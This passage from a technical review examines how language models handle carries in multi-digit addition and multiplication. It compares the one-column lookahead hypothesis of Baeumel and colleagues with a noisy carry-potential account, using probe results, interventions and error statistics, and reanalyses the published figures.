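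Most of the remaining failures had little to do with carrying. Sah traced 14 of them in a version that wrote one digit per token. In eight, the circuit produced the right answer and the language model then added more digits. For 10 + −8, for example, Qwen wrote the correct 2 and then a 0. Five were multiplications in Granite, where rounding in 16-bit arithmetic pushed a column across a carry threshold, and all five were correct in 32-bit arithmetic. In the last one, the circuit failed to detect the problem and stayed inactive.

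These results come from a single author and two small models, but like those of Quirke and colleagues, they show that neither the transformer architecture nor writing from left to right prevents exact addition, at least up to the lengths tested. When a pretrained model misses a cascading carry in a six-digit sum, the cause must be what it learned or how precisely it computes.

Quirke and colleagues trained on almost nothing but sums and made long cascades common, and Sah bypassed training, so their results don't show that ordinary pretraining would produce such a circuit. The results also don't extend to numbers of arbitrary length, since Sah's six-digit circuit stays inactive when an operand has seven or more digits.

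Finding out how far ahead a pretrained model looks takes sums chosen so that the deciding column lies a known distance to the right.

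## Looking one column ahead for carries

Baeumel and colleagues chose their sums this way to test the hypothesis that pretrained models look exactly one column ahead. Under this hypothesis, the model writes each digit using only the raw sums of that digit's column and the next column to the right. If the next column's raw sum leaves two carries possible, the model picks one at random.

Baeumel and colleagues first published this as a preprint in February 2025, with results for Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. They revised it for the BlackboxNLP workshop that November, replacing Gemma-7B with the newer Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and adding an intervention.

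### The rule and three examples

With m operands, the model's estimate of the carry into column i is one of two values, each with probability ½:

ĉ_i = ⌊t_(i−1) / 10⌋ or ⌊(t_(i−1) + c_max) / 10⌋

c_max = ⌊9m / 10⌋

The first value is the carry that the next column produces if it receives no carry. The second is the carry it produces if it receives the largest possible carry, which is 1 with two operands and 3 with four. If the two values agree, the model doesn't need to guess the carry. The model then writes the last digit of t_i + ĉ_i.

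Here is the rule applied to the hundreds digit of three sums from the paper.

| Sum | Tens column, t_1 | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | Digit under the rule | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 = 440 | 4 + 9 = 13 | ⌊13/10⌋ = 1 | ⌊14/10⌋ = 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 4 + 5 = 9 | ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 | ⌊10/10⌋ = 1 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901 | 8 + 6 + 9 + 5 = 28 | ⌊28/10⌋ = 2 | ⌊31/10⌋ = 3 | 8 or 9 | 9 |

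In the first sum, the tens column produces the same carry whatever the units digits are, so the rule always gives the correct digit. In the second, it gives the correct digit half the time. In the third, the units digits add up to 21 and produce a carry of 2, which raises the tens total to 30, so the correct carry into the hundreds is 3. The rule is again right half the time. A model that always chose the more likely carry would get this sum wrong, because the units column of four random numbers produces a carry of 2 or more only 40% of the time.

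One column of lookahead is always enough for the tens digit, because the units column never receives a carry. This holds even when the units digits of two numbers add up to 9, although the formula, taken literally, gives a random choice between two values for the tens digit in that case. With three-digit operands, the hypothesis therefore predicts carrying errors only at the hundreds digit and, in four-digit results, the thousands digit.

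### What probes find before the first digit

Baeumel and colleagues formed the hypothesis after probing for the three result digits just before the model wrote the hundreds digit. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the probes read the hundreds digit accurately. They read the tens digit notably better than the units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24% at every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. The researchers inferred that the models use the tens column at this point but not the units column. In Llama-3-8B, which writes all three digits as one token, the probes could read all three.

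To write the hundreds digit, the model needs the carry from the units column, not the units digit itself. These are different pieces of information, since a units digit of 2 can come from 1 + 1, which doesn't carry, or from 7 + 5, which does. A model could therefore represent the carry without representing the digit. The carry probes that Dalton trained on Olmo-3 worked even at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. But Dalton averaged the results over all columns, so they don't show how well the probes read the carry from the units column.

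The tens digit is also a complicated clue, because it depends on whether the units column carries. Someone who knew only the raw sum of the tens column would do best to always assume that the units don't carry, which gives the correct tens digit in 55% of random sums.

In the preprint, Baeumel and colleagues also report probe results for different carry situations. They describe the tens digit as relatively well represented whether or not the units column carries into it. If the probes were accurate in both situations, the models must have had some information about the units column after all.

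### Five carry situations

A more direct test uses the models' answers. Baeumel and colleagues constructed five sets of 100 two-operand sums, DS1 to DS5, which differ in where carries arise. In DS1, DS2 and DS4, the tens digits alone determine whether there is a carry into the hundreds. In DS3 and DS5, the tens digits add up to 9, so that carry depends on the units column.

The table gives the share of correct hundreds digits. The Gemma-7B figures come from the preprint and the Gemma-2 figures from the workshop version. The Mistral-7B figures are the same in both.

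| Set | Carries | Example | Estimated carry | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | None | 231 + 124 = 355 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| DS2 | From units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 0 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| DS3 | From units through tens to hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 0 or 1 | 77% | 81% | 68% | 94% |
| DS4 | From tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 = 415 | 1 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
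| DS5 | None, but the tens digits add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 0 or 1 | 71% | 86% | 75% | 80% |

The errors occur where the hypothesis predicts them. The models make many mistakes even on DS5, whose sums contain no carries. Uncertainty about a column that adds up to 9 explains these mistakes, whereas a general difficulty with carrying would not.

The size of the effect fits less well. Coin tosses would give about 50% on DS3 and DS5, and with 100 problems per set, chance would rarely move that figure by more than 10 percentage points. But all eight results are between 68% and 94%.

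A preference for carrying or not carrying can't explain this either. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B did unexpectedly well on DS3 because it tends to carry when unsure. But a model that ignored the units column and wrote the digit with the carry in 94% of undecided cases would get only about 6% of DS5 right, and Gemma-2-9B got 80%. If the hundreds and tens digits are similar in both sets, any model that ignores the units should have accuracies on DS3 and DS5 that add up to about 100%. The actual totals range from 143% to 174%.

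The excess over 100% gives a rough measure of how much the units column matters. Suppose that a model resolves a share r of undecided carries correctly and guesses the rest, choosing the carry with probability q. Then

accuracy on DS3 = r + (1 − r) q

accuracy on DS5 = r + (1 − r)(1 − q)

and the two add up to 1 + r. This gives an r of 0.43 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.48 for Mistral-7B, 0.67 for Gemma-7B and 0.74 for Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma-2-9B, q is about 0.77, so the model does seem to prefer carrying when it guesses, but on this account it guesses in only a quarter of the cases. The models may not really alternate between resolving and guessing. A weak signal from the units column that is present in every sum, but often too weak to decide the digit, could produce the same figures.

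A trained model is also unlikely to choose at random, as the rule does. Baeumel and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.1, dividing the logits by 0.1 before turning them into probabilities, which magnifies slight preferences. A model that used only the tens column and had learned the true odds for random sums would give 55% to no carry and 45% to a carry. At a temperature of 0.1, these become 88% and 12%, so the model would get about 12% of DS3 and 88% of DS5 right. None of the four models shows such a split.

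The digits that the models write after a wrong hundreds digit give a further hint. For 246 + 155 = 401, they tend to continue a wrong 3 to 391, which fits a missed carry, like the answer 392 for 147 + 255. For 256 + 142 = 398, they tend to continue a wrong 4 to 400. The 0 in the tens column fits an imagined carry, but the units column should still give 8. Baeumel and colleagues think that the model tries to stay numerically close to the correct result. This explanation fits 400 better than 391, since 399 also starts with 3 and is closer to 401.

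### How accurate one column of lookahead can be

The hypothesis also limits how often a model can write the hundreds digit correctly. For two operands, Baeumel and colleagues calculate this ceiling as

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

because 18 of the 19 possible raw sums settle the carry and the remaining one leaves a coin toss. With four operands, 9 of 37 raw sums leave the carry open, so the ceiling is 87.8%. Both figures treat all raw sums as equally likely. With random digits, 10% of carries are undecided for two operands and 30% for four, so for up to ten operands the ceiling is

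1 − (m − 1) / 20

or 95% for two operands and 85% for four. A model that sees only the next column can do better than this by always choosing the likelier carry. The table compares the three calculations for the carry into the hundreds.

| Operands | Ceiling in the paper | Coin toss, random digits | Likelier carry, random digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90.0% | 96.6% |
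| 4 | 87.8% | 85.0% | 95.1% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75.0% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55.0% | 93.1% |

On the preprint's 5,000 two-operand sums, Mistral-7B wrote 94.6% of the hundreds digits correctly when given only the problem (zero-shot) and 97.5% when given one solved example first (one-shot). Gemma-7B reached 97.1% and 98.0%. The preprint presents these results as an almost exact match with 97.4%. But three of the four exceed the corrected ceiling of 95% by 2 to 3 percentage points, and the sampling error for 5,000 problems is only about 0.3 points.

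Part of the gap may come from the choice of problems, because Baeumel and colleagues used only additions with answers up to 999. If they simply discarded problems with larger answers, carries into the hundreds would be somewhat rarer than in fully random additions, and a model that assumed no carry in every undecided case would get 96.1% right. The same three results are still above 96.1%.

A model that scores above this limit must be using the units column in some way, because no rule that ignores the units can do better. Gemma-2-9B is the clearest case, scoring 98.8% zero-shot and 99.2% one-shot. Both scores exceed even the 97.4% ceiling still given in the workshop version, although Baeumel and colleagues describe the heuristic in that version's published abstract as "an upper bound for LLM performance".

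A result close to the ceiling isn't good evidence for the hypothesis either. Mistral-7B's zero-shot accuracy was 94.6%, about what a coin toss on undecided carries would give, but it got only about a quarter of the hundreds digits wrong in DS3 and DS5. About one random sum in ten has such an undecided carry, so these carries should lower its accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. Its error rate was 5.4%, so about half of its errors seem to have another cause. That cause can't be identified from the other three sets, because the model made no mistakes at the hundreds digit there.

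### More than two numbers

Baeumel and colleagues then extended the test to sums of up to 11 three-digit numbers, again with 5,000 problems for each number of operands. As operands were added, accuracy on the first digit fell roughly in line with the paper's predicted ceiling, which they take as further evidence for the hypothesis. With 8 to 11 operands, the models did worse than predicted. They list this shortfall among the preprint's limitations and suggest that sums of so many numbers may be rare in the training data.

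The ceiling falls steeply, though, almost entirely because the hypothesis has models choose undecided carries at random. As the table above shows, a model that looked one column ahead and always chose the likelier carry would still write 93.1% of the digits correctly with ten operands. More carries are undecided with more operands, but most of them are easy to predict. The hypothesis therefore explains the decline only if models choose at random even when one carry is much likelier than the other, which pretraining discourages.

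The units digit offers a way to check whether lookahead is the problem at all. It needs no carry, because there is nothing to its right, and the model writes it last. These are the preprint's zero-shot results:

| Operands | Mistral-7B, whole answer | Mistral-7B, units digit | Gemma-7B, whole answer | Gemma-7B, units digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.4% | 95.4% | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 64.0% | 37.6% | 58.3% |
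| 6 | 5.5% | 32.9% | 2.1% | 21.3% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 9.8% |

With four operands, both models already get more than a third of the units digits wrong, and with ten they do no better than chance. Some of these errors may follow from errors in earlier digits, as in the answer 400 instead of 398. But so many errors suggest that the models have trouble adding a column of many digits, with or without an incoming carry. If so, their carry estimates would also get worse, because a model that gets the next column's raw sum wrong can get its carry wrong too.

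Llama-3-8B's accuracy also fell as the number of operands grew, from 99.2% on sums with two operands to 59.5% with four and 1.7% with ten. This happened even though up to three digits of each result fit into its first token, which leaves it fewer carries between tokens to predict than the other two models.

The two-operand sets are therefore better evidence than the multi-operand results, because they vary the carries while keeping the number of digits per column the same. This separates uncertainty about carries from the difficulty of adding up a column.

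### Swapping the carry from the next column

The workshop version adds an intervention on Gemma-2-9B, using neurons identified in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025). This companion study by the same team found that models process the digits of a result through separate groups of neurons. When Gemma-2-9B is about to write the hundreds digit, it has a clear group for the hundreds, a weaker one for the tens and none for the units. Baeumel and colleagues suspected that the tens group signals whether a carry is coming.

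They tested this on 200 pairs of problems. In one pair, the base problem is 347 + 231 = 578, where the tens column doesn't carry. The source problem is 347 + 482 = 829, where it does. They ran both and replaced the activations of the tens group in layers 28 to 31 of the base run with those from the source run. If the group passes on the carry, the hundreds digit of the base answer should change from 5 to 6.

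On average, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. The swap seems to have transferred only the carry. The source problem's hundreds digits add up to 7 and its result begins with 8, so if the swap had also transferred those hundreds digits, the answer should have moved towards 7 or 8 instead of 6. Dalton couldn't control a carry this selectively in the earlier experiments on Olmo-3, but those interventions took place in the middle of written working.

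The result is good evidence that Gemma-2-9B looks at least one column ahead, but it doesn't show that the model looks no further, because in problems like these the tens column produces the carry by itself. A suitable test would use two problems with the same tens digits, such as 347 + 251 = 598 and 347 + 253 = 600. The tens digits add up to 9 in both, but only the second has a carry from the units. If swapping the tens group between them also raised the hundreds digit from 5 to 6, the group would be passing on cascading carries too, contrary to the hypothesis. Baeumel and colleagues report no such swap.

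The lack of a units group leaves a similar gap. The tens group's activity could already include the carry from the units, just as the tens digit does.

### Larger and newer models

Baeumel and colleagues tested fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, and in their preprint they left open whether larger ones look further ahead. In the workshop version they added Llama-3-70B, which had the same weak point as Llama-3-8B on six-digit sums, and concluded that size makes no difference. The results for the two Gemma-2 models suggest otherwise. By the measure used above, the 9B model resolved about 74% of undecided carries and the 2B model about 43%. Two models from one family can't establish a trend, but they show that the amount of information from beyond the next column can differ considerably between models. The preprint also leaves open whether the short lookahead affects subtraction, and whether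 models learn it specifically for arithmetic or also have it in other kinds of text.

Later studies provide less direct evidence. *The Shape of Addition* describes errors in which a model still recovers a column's raw sum but writes a digit that is one too high or too low, as if it had misjudged the carry by one. This suggests that the error comes from the carry, but doesn't show how many columns the model considered. Bie and colleagues found in 2026 that frontier models still make mistakes at close carries, but they did not separate columns with a raw sum of 9 from the rest.

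Nobody appears to have repeated the DS3 and DS5 comparison on the large models of 2026. It requires only the models' answers, so it would also work on closed models if they can be kept from reasoning first. Longer numbers would make it more informative, because the deciding column could lie two, three or more places beyond the next one. A model with a fixed lookahead of one column would do equally badly at all these distances, while a model that uses every column but gives less weight to distant ones should get gradually worse as the distance grows.

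## Carries as a noisy continuous quantity

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen and colleagues propose that pretrained models estimate a number called the carry potential and round it down to get the carry. The carry potential is a sum over all the columns that gives distant ones less weight. A small error in the estimate doesn't change the carry in most sums, but it produces a wrong carry when the true value is close to a whole number.

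### Carry potential

The carry potential of column i is the value of all the columns to its right, divided by 10^i:

Φ_i = t_(i−1)/10 + t_(i−2)/100 + … + t_0/10^i

Wen and colleagues use the example 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, where the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential of the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. A quicker way to calculate it is to drop each operand's hundreds digit, put a decimal point before the remaining digits, and add the resulting decimals: 0.23 + 0.92 + 0.36 = 1.51.

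The whole part, 1, is the true carry into the hundreds. To see that this always works, note that the potential of each column follows from that of its right neighbour:

Φ_(i+1) = (t_i + Φ_i) / 10

The units column has a potential of 0 and a carry of 0. Suppose the whole part of Φ_i is the carry c_i. Since t_i is a whole number, the whole part of t_i + Φ_i is t_i + c_i, the column total T_i. Rounding down before dividing by 10 doesn't change the whole part of the result, so the whole part of Φ_(i+1) is ⌊T_i / 10⌋, the carry into the next column.

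The fractional part contains the rest of the answer. In the example, .51 gives the last two digits of 651. The next digit of the answer is 0 when the potential is just above a whole number and 9 when it is just below. With two operands, the potential is between 0.9 and 1.1 exactly when the next column's total is 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues' close carries are therefore the columns that put the potential within 0.1 of the threshold.

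Long cascades can bring the potential much closer to 1, the threshold for a carry. At the ten-thousands place, the potential is 1.0000 for 4999 + 5001, which produces a carry, and 0.9999 for 4999 + 5000, which does not.

### Rounding a noisy estimate

In the model that Wen and colleagues propose, the network doesn't have the exact potential but an estimate with a random error ε, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It rounds this estimate down:

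ĉ_i = ⌊Φ_i + ε⌋

Let δ be the fractional part of Φ_i. The carry comes out too low if ε is below −δ, and too high if ε is at least 1 − δ. Q(z) is the probability that a normal variable lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the probability of falling more than z below the mean is the same. The chance of a wrong carry is therefore

P(error | Φ) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

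With σ = 0.05, this gives 50% at a whole number, 16% at a distance of 0.05, 2.3% at 0.1 and practically nothing at 0.2. Plotted against Φ, the error rate has a peak at every whole number and a flat floor in between, which Wen and colleagues compare to a bathtub. (The formula also produces a peak at Φ = 0, but the carry there would have to be −1, so that threshold is best ignored.)

In one error printed in the paper, the model had to add 651507672825, 369229089834 and 294552136401, and wrote 1315289000060 instead of 1315288899060. The first wrong digit is in column 6, a 9 instead of an 8. The last six digits of the operands add up to 899060, so the potential there is 0.899 and the true carry is 0. The estimate would have to be 0.101 too high to produce a carry of 1, which under the formula happens about 2% of the time if σ is 0.05. A model that looked one column ahead would not make this mistake,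 because the digits in the next column to the right add up to 7 and three numbers can add a carry of at most 2 to that, so that column cannot produce a carry. The model's answer is only about 100,000 too high on a sum of 1.3 trillion, and it has zeros after the wrong 9, much like the answer 400 for 256 + 142.

The formula also gives an overall error rate. In random sums, every fractional part is about equally likely, and averaging over them yields

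P(error) ≈ 2σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.8σ

for each digit that can receive a carry. In sums of two numbers, nearly all of these errors fall on close carries, which make up about a fifth of columns, so the error rate at a close carry is about 4σ. An error rate of 5% per close carry would correspond to a σ of about 0.0125. If σ doesn't depend on the length of the numbers, this rate stays the same at every length, and the account agrees with the roughly independent close carry errors that Bie and colleagues found.

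### The final layer of Qwen3-4B

Wen and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers that reads and writes each digit as a separate token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers, in which a column can receive a carry of 0, 1 or 2. They stopped each answer at the first wrong digit so no error could result from an earlier one. They then selected sums so that all three carries were equally common at the fifth digit, and looked at the vector in the final layer just before the model wrote that digit.

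UMAP, a method that arranges points in a plane so that neighbours stay close together, maps these 2,560-dimensional vectors into ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. This is expected, since the final vector determines the next token. Within each cluster, the points separate by the carry into the column. For example, a 3 from a raw sum of 3 lies apart from a 3 from a raw sum of 2 and a carry of 1.

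Points with the same last digit of the raw sum form a path through neighbouring clusters. For a raw sum ending in 1, the path runs from the digit 1 with no carry to the digit 2 with a carry of 1, then to the digit 3 with a carry of 2. Correct answers lie mostly near the centres of the clusters along these paths, and wrong answers lie mostly in the gaps between clusters. The position along a path changes gradually with the potential Φ, so a column with Φ = 0.9 lies closer to the next cluster than one with Φ = 0.1.

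Wen and colleagues also measured angles between the original vectors, because a flat map can distort distances and a simpler linear projection showed only the digit clusters. Along the paths, vectors were farther from a cluster's centre when their potential was farther from the cluster's typical value. The exceptions were raw sums ending in 8 or 9, where a path would have to connect the digits 9 and 0, which lie at opposite ends of the arrangement. The rounding formula, by contrast, treats a slip from 9 to 0 like any other.

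The gradual ordering is good evidence that the final vector contains more than the digit and the carry. But since the fractional part of Φ is the rest of the answer, the same ordering would appear if the vector held partial information about the next digit. Baeumel and colleagues found such information in other models, where their probes read the tens digit before the model had generated the hundreds digit. The geometry alone can't show whether the network adds up a carry potential or prepares the next digit in some other way.

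### Pushing the vector towards another carry

Wen and colleagues tested whether the position on a path affects the answer, using the path for raw sums ending in 3. They computed the direction from the centre of the cluster for digit 4 with a carry of 1 to the centre of the cluster for digit 5 with a carry of 2. They then added this direction to final-layer vectors in increasing amounts α and recorded when the output switched between 4 and 5. A positive α moves the vector towards the higher carry.

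| Case | Φ | Digit written | Correct digit | α at which the digit switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, carry 1 | 1.62 | 4 | 4 | about 0.5 |
| Carry too high | 1.96 | 5 | 4 | about −0.1 |
| Carry too low | 2.00 | 4 | 5 | about 0.3 |
| Correct, carry 2 | 2.36 | 5 | 5 | about −0.5 |

The two wrong answers switched after a smaller push than the two correct ones, as the account predicts. However, these are four examples from a single path, and the intervention is at the final layer, where moving from the cluster for 4 to the cluster for 5 raises the logit of 5 relative to that of 4 almost by construction. The experiment shows that the model's preference between the two digits is weak when Φ is near a whole number, but not that the network computed the preference from a carry potential. Probes could read the raw sum and the carry from layer 24 on, so a push at that layer that changed the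 carry but not the raw sum would be a stronger test. The evidence would be stronger still if a direction taken from one raw sum also worked on others.

### How well the noise formula fits

Wen and colleagues then calculated Φ for every digit in their data and compared it with the rate of off-by-one errors. Errors were most frequent when Φ was near a whole number and least frequent when it was near values such as 1.5. The formula fitted this pattern best with σ ≈ 0.05, accounting for 80% of the variation in the error rate across values of Φ (R² = 0.80). The pattern holds for digits in the middle of the answer but not for the first digit or for the last, which never receives a carry.

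The model always chose its most likely token, so apart from small numerical effects, it would repeat any mistake when given the same sum again. The "noise" ε therefore stands for everything about a sum that shifts the model's estimate but that Φ leaves out. It could reflect limited precision, a systematic dependence on particular digits, or both.

A σ of 0.05 also seems too small to account for all the errors. The 0.8σ rule lets one compare the fitted noise with the error rates Wen and colleagues report from a separate experiment on the same models and tasks.

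| Model | Task | Fitted σ | Wrong digits implied by σ | Wrong digits observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Three 10-digit numbers | 0.05 | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Three 12-digit numbers | 0.05 | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Three 10-digit numbers | 0.07 | 5.6% | 27.1% |

With 4% of digits wrong, Qwen3-4B would get about two thirds of the sums completely right, but it got 28%. Errors unrelated to carrying can't explain most of this gap, because 657 of the 705 wrong digits classified at the fifth position were off by one. σ may differ a lot between sums. A mixture of precise and imprecise estimates would produce a sharp peak at each whole number and many more estimates far from it than a single normal curve would.

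The fitted noise also rose with the number of operands, from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even a potential halfway between two whole numbers, where errors are least likely, leads to an error 4.6% of the time. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's attention is spread too thinly to collect so many digits accurately. Some of the increase may also come from mistakes in adding the digits within each column, because Baeumel and colleagues' models got many units digits wrong in sums of four or more numbers, and the units digit doesn't depend on a carry.

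In one of Quirke and colleagues' small addition models, which had not finished training, Wen and colleagues found the same paths between digit clusters and the same peaks in the error rate. In a fully trained one, the clusters were more clearly separated. Making a continuous estimate could therefore be a stage in learning an exact procedure, and pretrained language models may not have got past that stage. Two checkpoints of a specialized model are thin evidence for this, though.

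### Supplying the true carry or the true raw sum

The account so far assumes that the model adds each column correctly and gets only the carry wrong. Wen and colleagues use this assumption to infer the model's carry, so they count an off-by-one digit as an off-by-one carry. But the digit would be the same if the column sum were off by one before the carry was added.

They checked the assumption with a probe for the raw sum, which can take any value from 0 to 27. The probe was correct 89% of the time on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so they acknowledge that some errors may come from the column addition. When the probe recovered the correct raw sum of a wrong answer, the vector usually lay close to the boundary with a neighbouring digit. When it didn't, the vectors were widely scattered, which suggests a different kind of failure.

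An ablation compares the two parts more directly. It uses a correction method in which one probe reads the last digit of the raw sum and another estimates the carry potential. The version tested here always replaces the model's digit with the one the two probes imply. The researchers then replaced one probe's output with the true value.

| Raw sum from | Carry from | Digits correct | Wrong digits corrected | Correct digits kept |
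|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Probe | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| Probe | True value | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True value | Probe | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Using the true carry improves overall accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, while using the true raw sum improves it by only 3.8. Wen and colleagues conclude that the noisy carry potential is the main cause of the errors.

The other two columns point to a weaker conclusion. With the true carry supplied, the method gives the right digit exactly when the raw-sum probe is right. On digits that the model got wrong, this was the case 69.3% of the time. By the same reasoning, the carry probe was right on 65.4% of them. For the mistakes that the account is meant to explain, the two quantities were thus about equally hard to read. Most of the carry's apparent importance comes from digits that the model had already got right, where the carry probe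 spoiled 5.4% of answers and the raw-sum probe only 1.0%. This says more about the difficulty of rounding a probe's estimate than about the model's own errors. (The 96.0% also looks slightly too high. About 14% of the digits were wrong to begin with, and with that share the row's other two figures give about 95%.)

A probe can also fail on a wrong answer even when the model still holds the information. In the final layer, the digit that the model is about to write dominates the vector. A probe could compute the raw sum by subtracting the carry from that digit, which would work for correct answers but fail whenever the digit was wrong. The ablation is consistent with errors in both the carry and the raw sum, but it doesn't show how many come from each.

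### Noise or a short lookahead

A noisy estimate of the carry potential behaves much like a short lookahead. If the next column's raw sum changes by 1, the potential changes by 0.1, or two standard deviations at σ = 0.05. The same change in the second column to the right shifts it by 0.01, a fifth of a standard deviation. Even changing that column's raw sum from 0 to 18, the full range for two digits, shifts the potential by only 0.18, and the same change in the third column shifts it by 0.018. The model would therefore use the next column reliably, the second partly, and the rest hardly at all. The lookahead is roughly log₁₀(1/σ) columns wide, or about 1.3 columns for σ = 0.05, and each further column requires σ to be ten times smaller.

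For individual sums, however, the predictions can differ sharply. The table gives the expected error rate at the hundreds digit for the noise model with σ = 0.05 and for the one-column lookahead of Baeumel and colleagues, which predicts a carry with probability 0.5 when the next raw sum is 9.

| Sum | Raw sums of tens and units | Φ_2 | Noisy rounding | One-column lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
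| 240 + 350 = 590 | 9, 0 | 0.90 | 2% | 50% |
| 244 + 355 = 599 | 9, 9 | 0.99 | 42% | 50% |
| 249 + 349 = 598 | 8, 18 | 0.98 | 34% | 0% |
| 250 + 350 = 600 | 10, 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |
| 270 + 350 = 620 | 12, 0 | 1.20 | 0% | 0% |

The value of σ comes from sums of three long numbers, and it may well be smaller for two short ones. But for 250 + 350, the formula gives 50% however small σ is, because the potential lies exactly on the threshold. A capable model is very unlikely to get this sum wrong half the time.

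No published experiment appears to have tested the two accounts against each other. Both predict errors on close carries with a raw sum of 9, but only noisy rounding predicts errors on the other close carries. Bie and colleagues did not separate these two groups.

The peaks that Wen and colleagues found near whole numbers don't settle whether noise or a coin toss explains the errors either. With three operands, the next column leaves the carry open if its raw sum is 8, 9, 18 or 19. In random sums, a coin toss in these cases would also produce a peak of 50% at each whole number, but a wider one. The coin toss would give an error rate of 45% at Φ = 0.95 and 28% at Φ = 0.90, while noise of 0.05 would give 16% and 2%. The narrow fitted curve is therefore evidence against the coin toss. The overall error rate fits the coin toss better, since it would get about 10% of the digits wrong and Qwen3-4B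 got 13.7% wrong. Wen and colleagues did not fit the lookahead rule to their data for comparison.

The closest thing to a test is the five sets of sums in which Baeumel and colleagues varied the carries. If the digits in each set are random within its constraints, noisy rounding with σ = 0.05 predicts the following for the hundreds digit.

| Set | Noisy rounding | One-column lookahead | Mistral-7B, observed | Gemma-7B, observed |
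|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1, no carries | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DS2, carry from units to tens only | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| DS3, carry from units through tens | 68% | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| DS4, carry from tens | 97% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| DS5, tens add up to 9, no carry | 76% | 50% | 71% | 86% |

Noisy rounding does clearly better on DS3 and DS5, where the coin toss greatly underestimates accuracy. Noisy rounding also underestimates accuracy somewhat on DS3, but its σ comes from a different model and task. It also explains, without further assumptions, why the units digits have some influence but not enough.

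The DS4 results are evidence against noisy rounding. About a fifth of the sums in DS4 should have tens digits that add up to exactly 10, and noisy rounding would often miss the carry in these. This should cause about 6 errors in the two models' 200 answers, but there was only 1. DS4 has too few sums to be sure, particularly if it happened to contain few whose tens digits add up to 10.

Both results would make sense if the models read the next column exactly and everything beyond it imprecisely. They would then make errors only when the next raw sum is 9, as under the lookahead hypothesis, but less often when the units add up to 0 or 18 than when they add up to 9 or 10. One could test this by sorting the answers that Baeumel and colleagues have already collected, DS3 and DS5 by the sum of the units digits and DS4 by whether the tens digits add up to 10.

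### Multiplication errors that keep parity

If noisy rounding of carries is a general mechanism for arithmetic, it should also appear in multiplication, where a column's raw sum adds products of digits. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested this with five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, ranging from single-digit problems to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. The prompts contained only the problem and an equals sign, and the models could write at most 10 tokens.

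When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two two-digit numbers, its error rate did not peak at whole numbers. The rounding formula fit best at σ = 0.13, with an R² of −1.74, which means its squared error was 2.74 times that of predicting the average error rate everywhere. Adjusting σ can do little to improve the fit, because the formula gives an error rate of at least 50% at whole numbers for any σ.

This failure does not rule out noisy carries in multiplication. The carry potential can be much larger than in addition. In 99 × 99, the units column adds up to 81 and the tens column to 81 + 81 = 162, so the potential of the hundreds column is 16.2 + 0.81 = 17.01. In addition, the noise grows with the number of operands, which might suggest that it grows with the size of the potential. If it does, a single σ can't fit both small and large products. Once the noise is large enough, the peaks disappear. Bolton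 and colleagues point to the wide range of potentials and to the many partial products that the model has to add up.

The wrong digits are harder to reconcile with noisy carries. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of these wrong digits had the same parity as the correct one (both even or both odd). Choosing a wrong digit at random would give 44.4%, since only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. A carry that is off by one changes the digit's parity, so off-by-one carries can account for at most 7.3% of these errors. Larger carry errors could explain the pattern only if they were nearly always even, and there is no reason to expect that from random noise.

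The pattern also appears in harder problems. When the model multiplied two three-digit numbers, 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity. So did 89.8% of its wrong units digits, but this is weaker evidence because three quarters of products are even and the model favours even digits anyway. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, which fits a noisy carry better, but these figures come from fewer cases because only the largest products reach those columns.

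Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model stores numbers in periodic codes, from which it can recover a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. They did not look inside the models to check this. The effect also varies greatly between models.

| Model, from most to least accurate | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
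| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

Llama's and Gemma's wrong digits have the correct parity about as often as chance predicts. These models may lack the parity effect, or they may get so many products wrong that their digits are close to guesses. Llama also reads up to three digits as one token, but separating the digits with spaces did not produce the effect. Among the Qwen models, a stronger effect doesn't go with better arithmetic. The 0.8B model solved more problems than the 2B model, but its wrong digits had the correct parity much less often.

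## How numbers are encoded and where precision runs out

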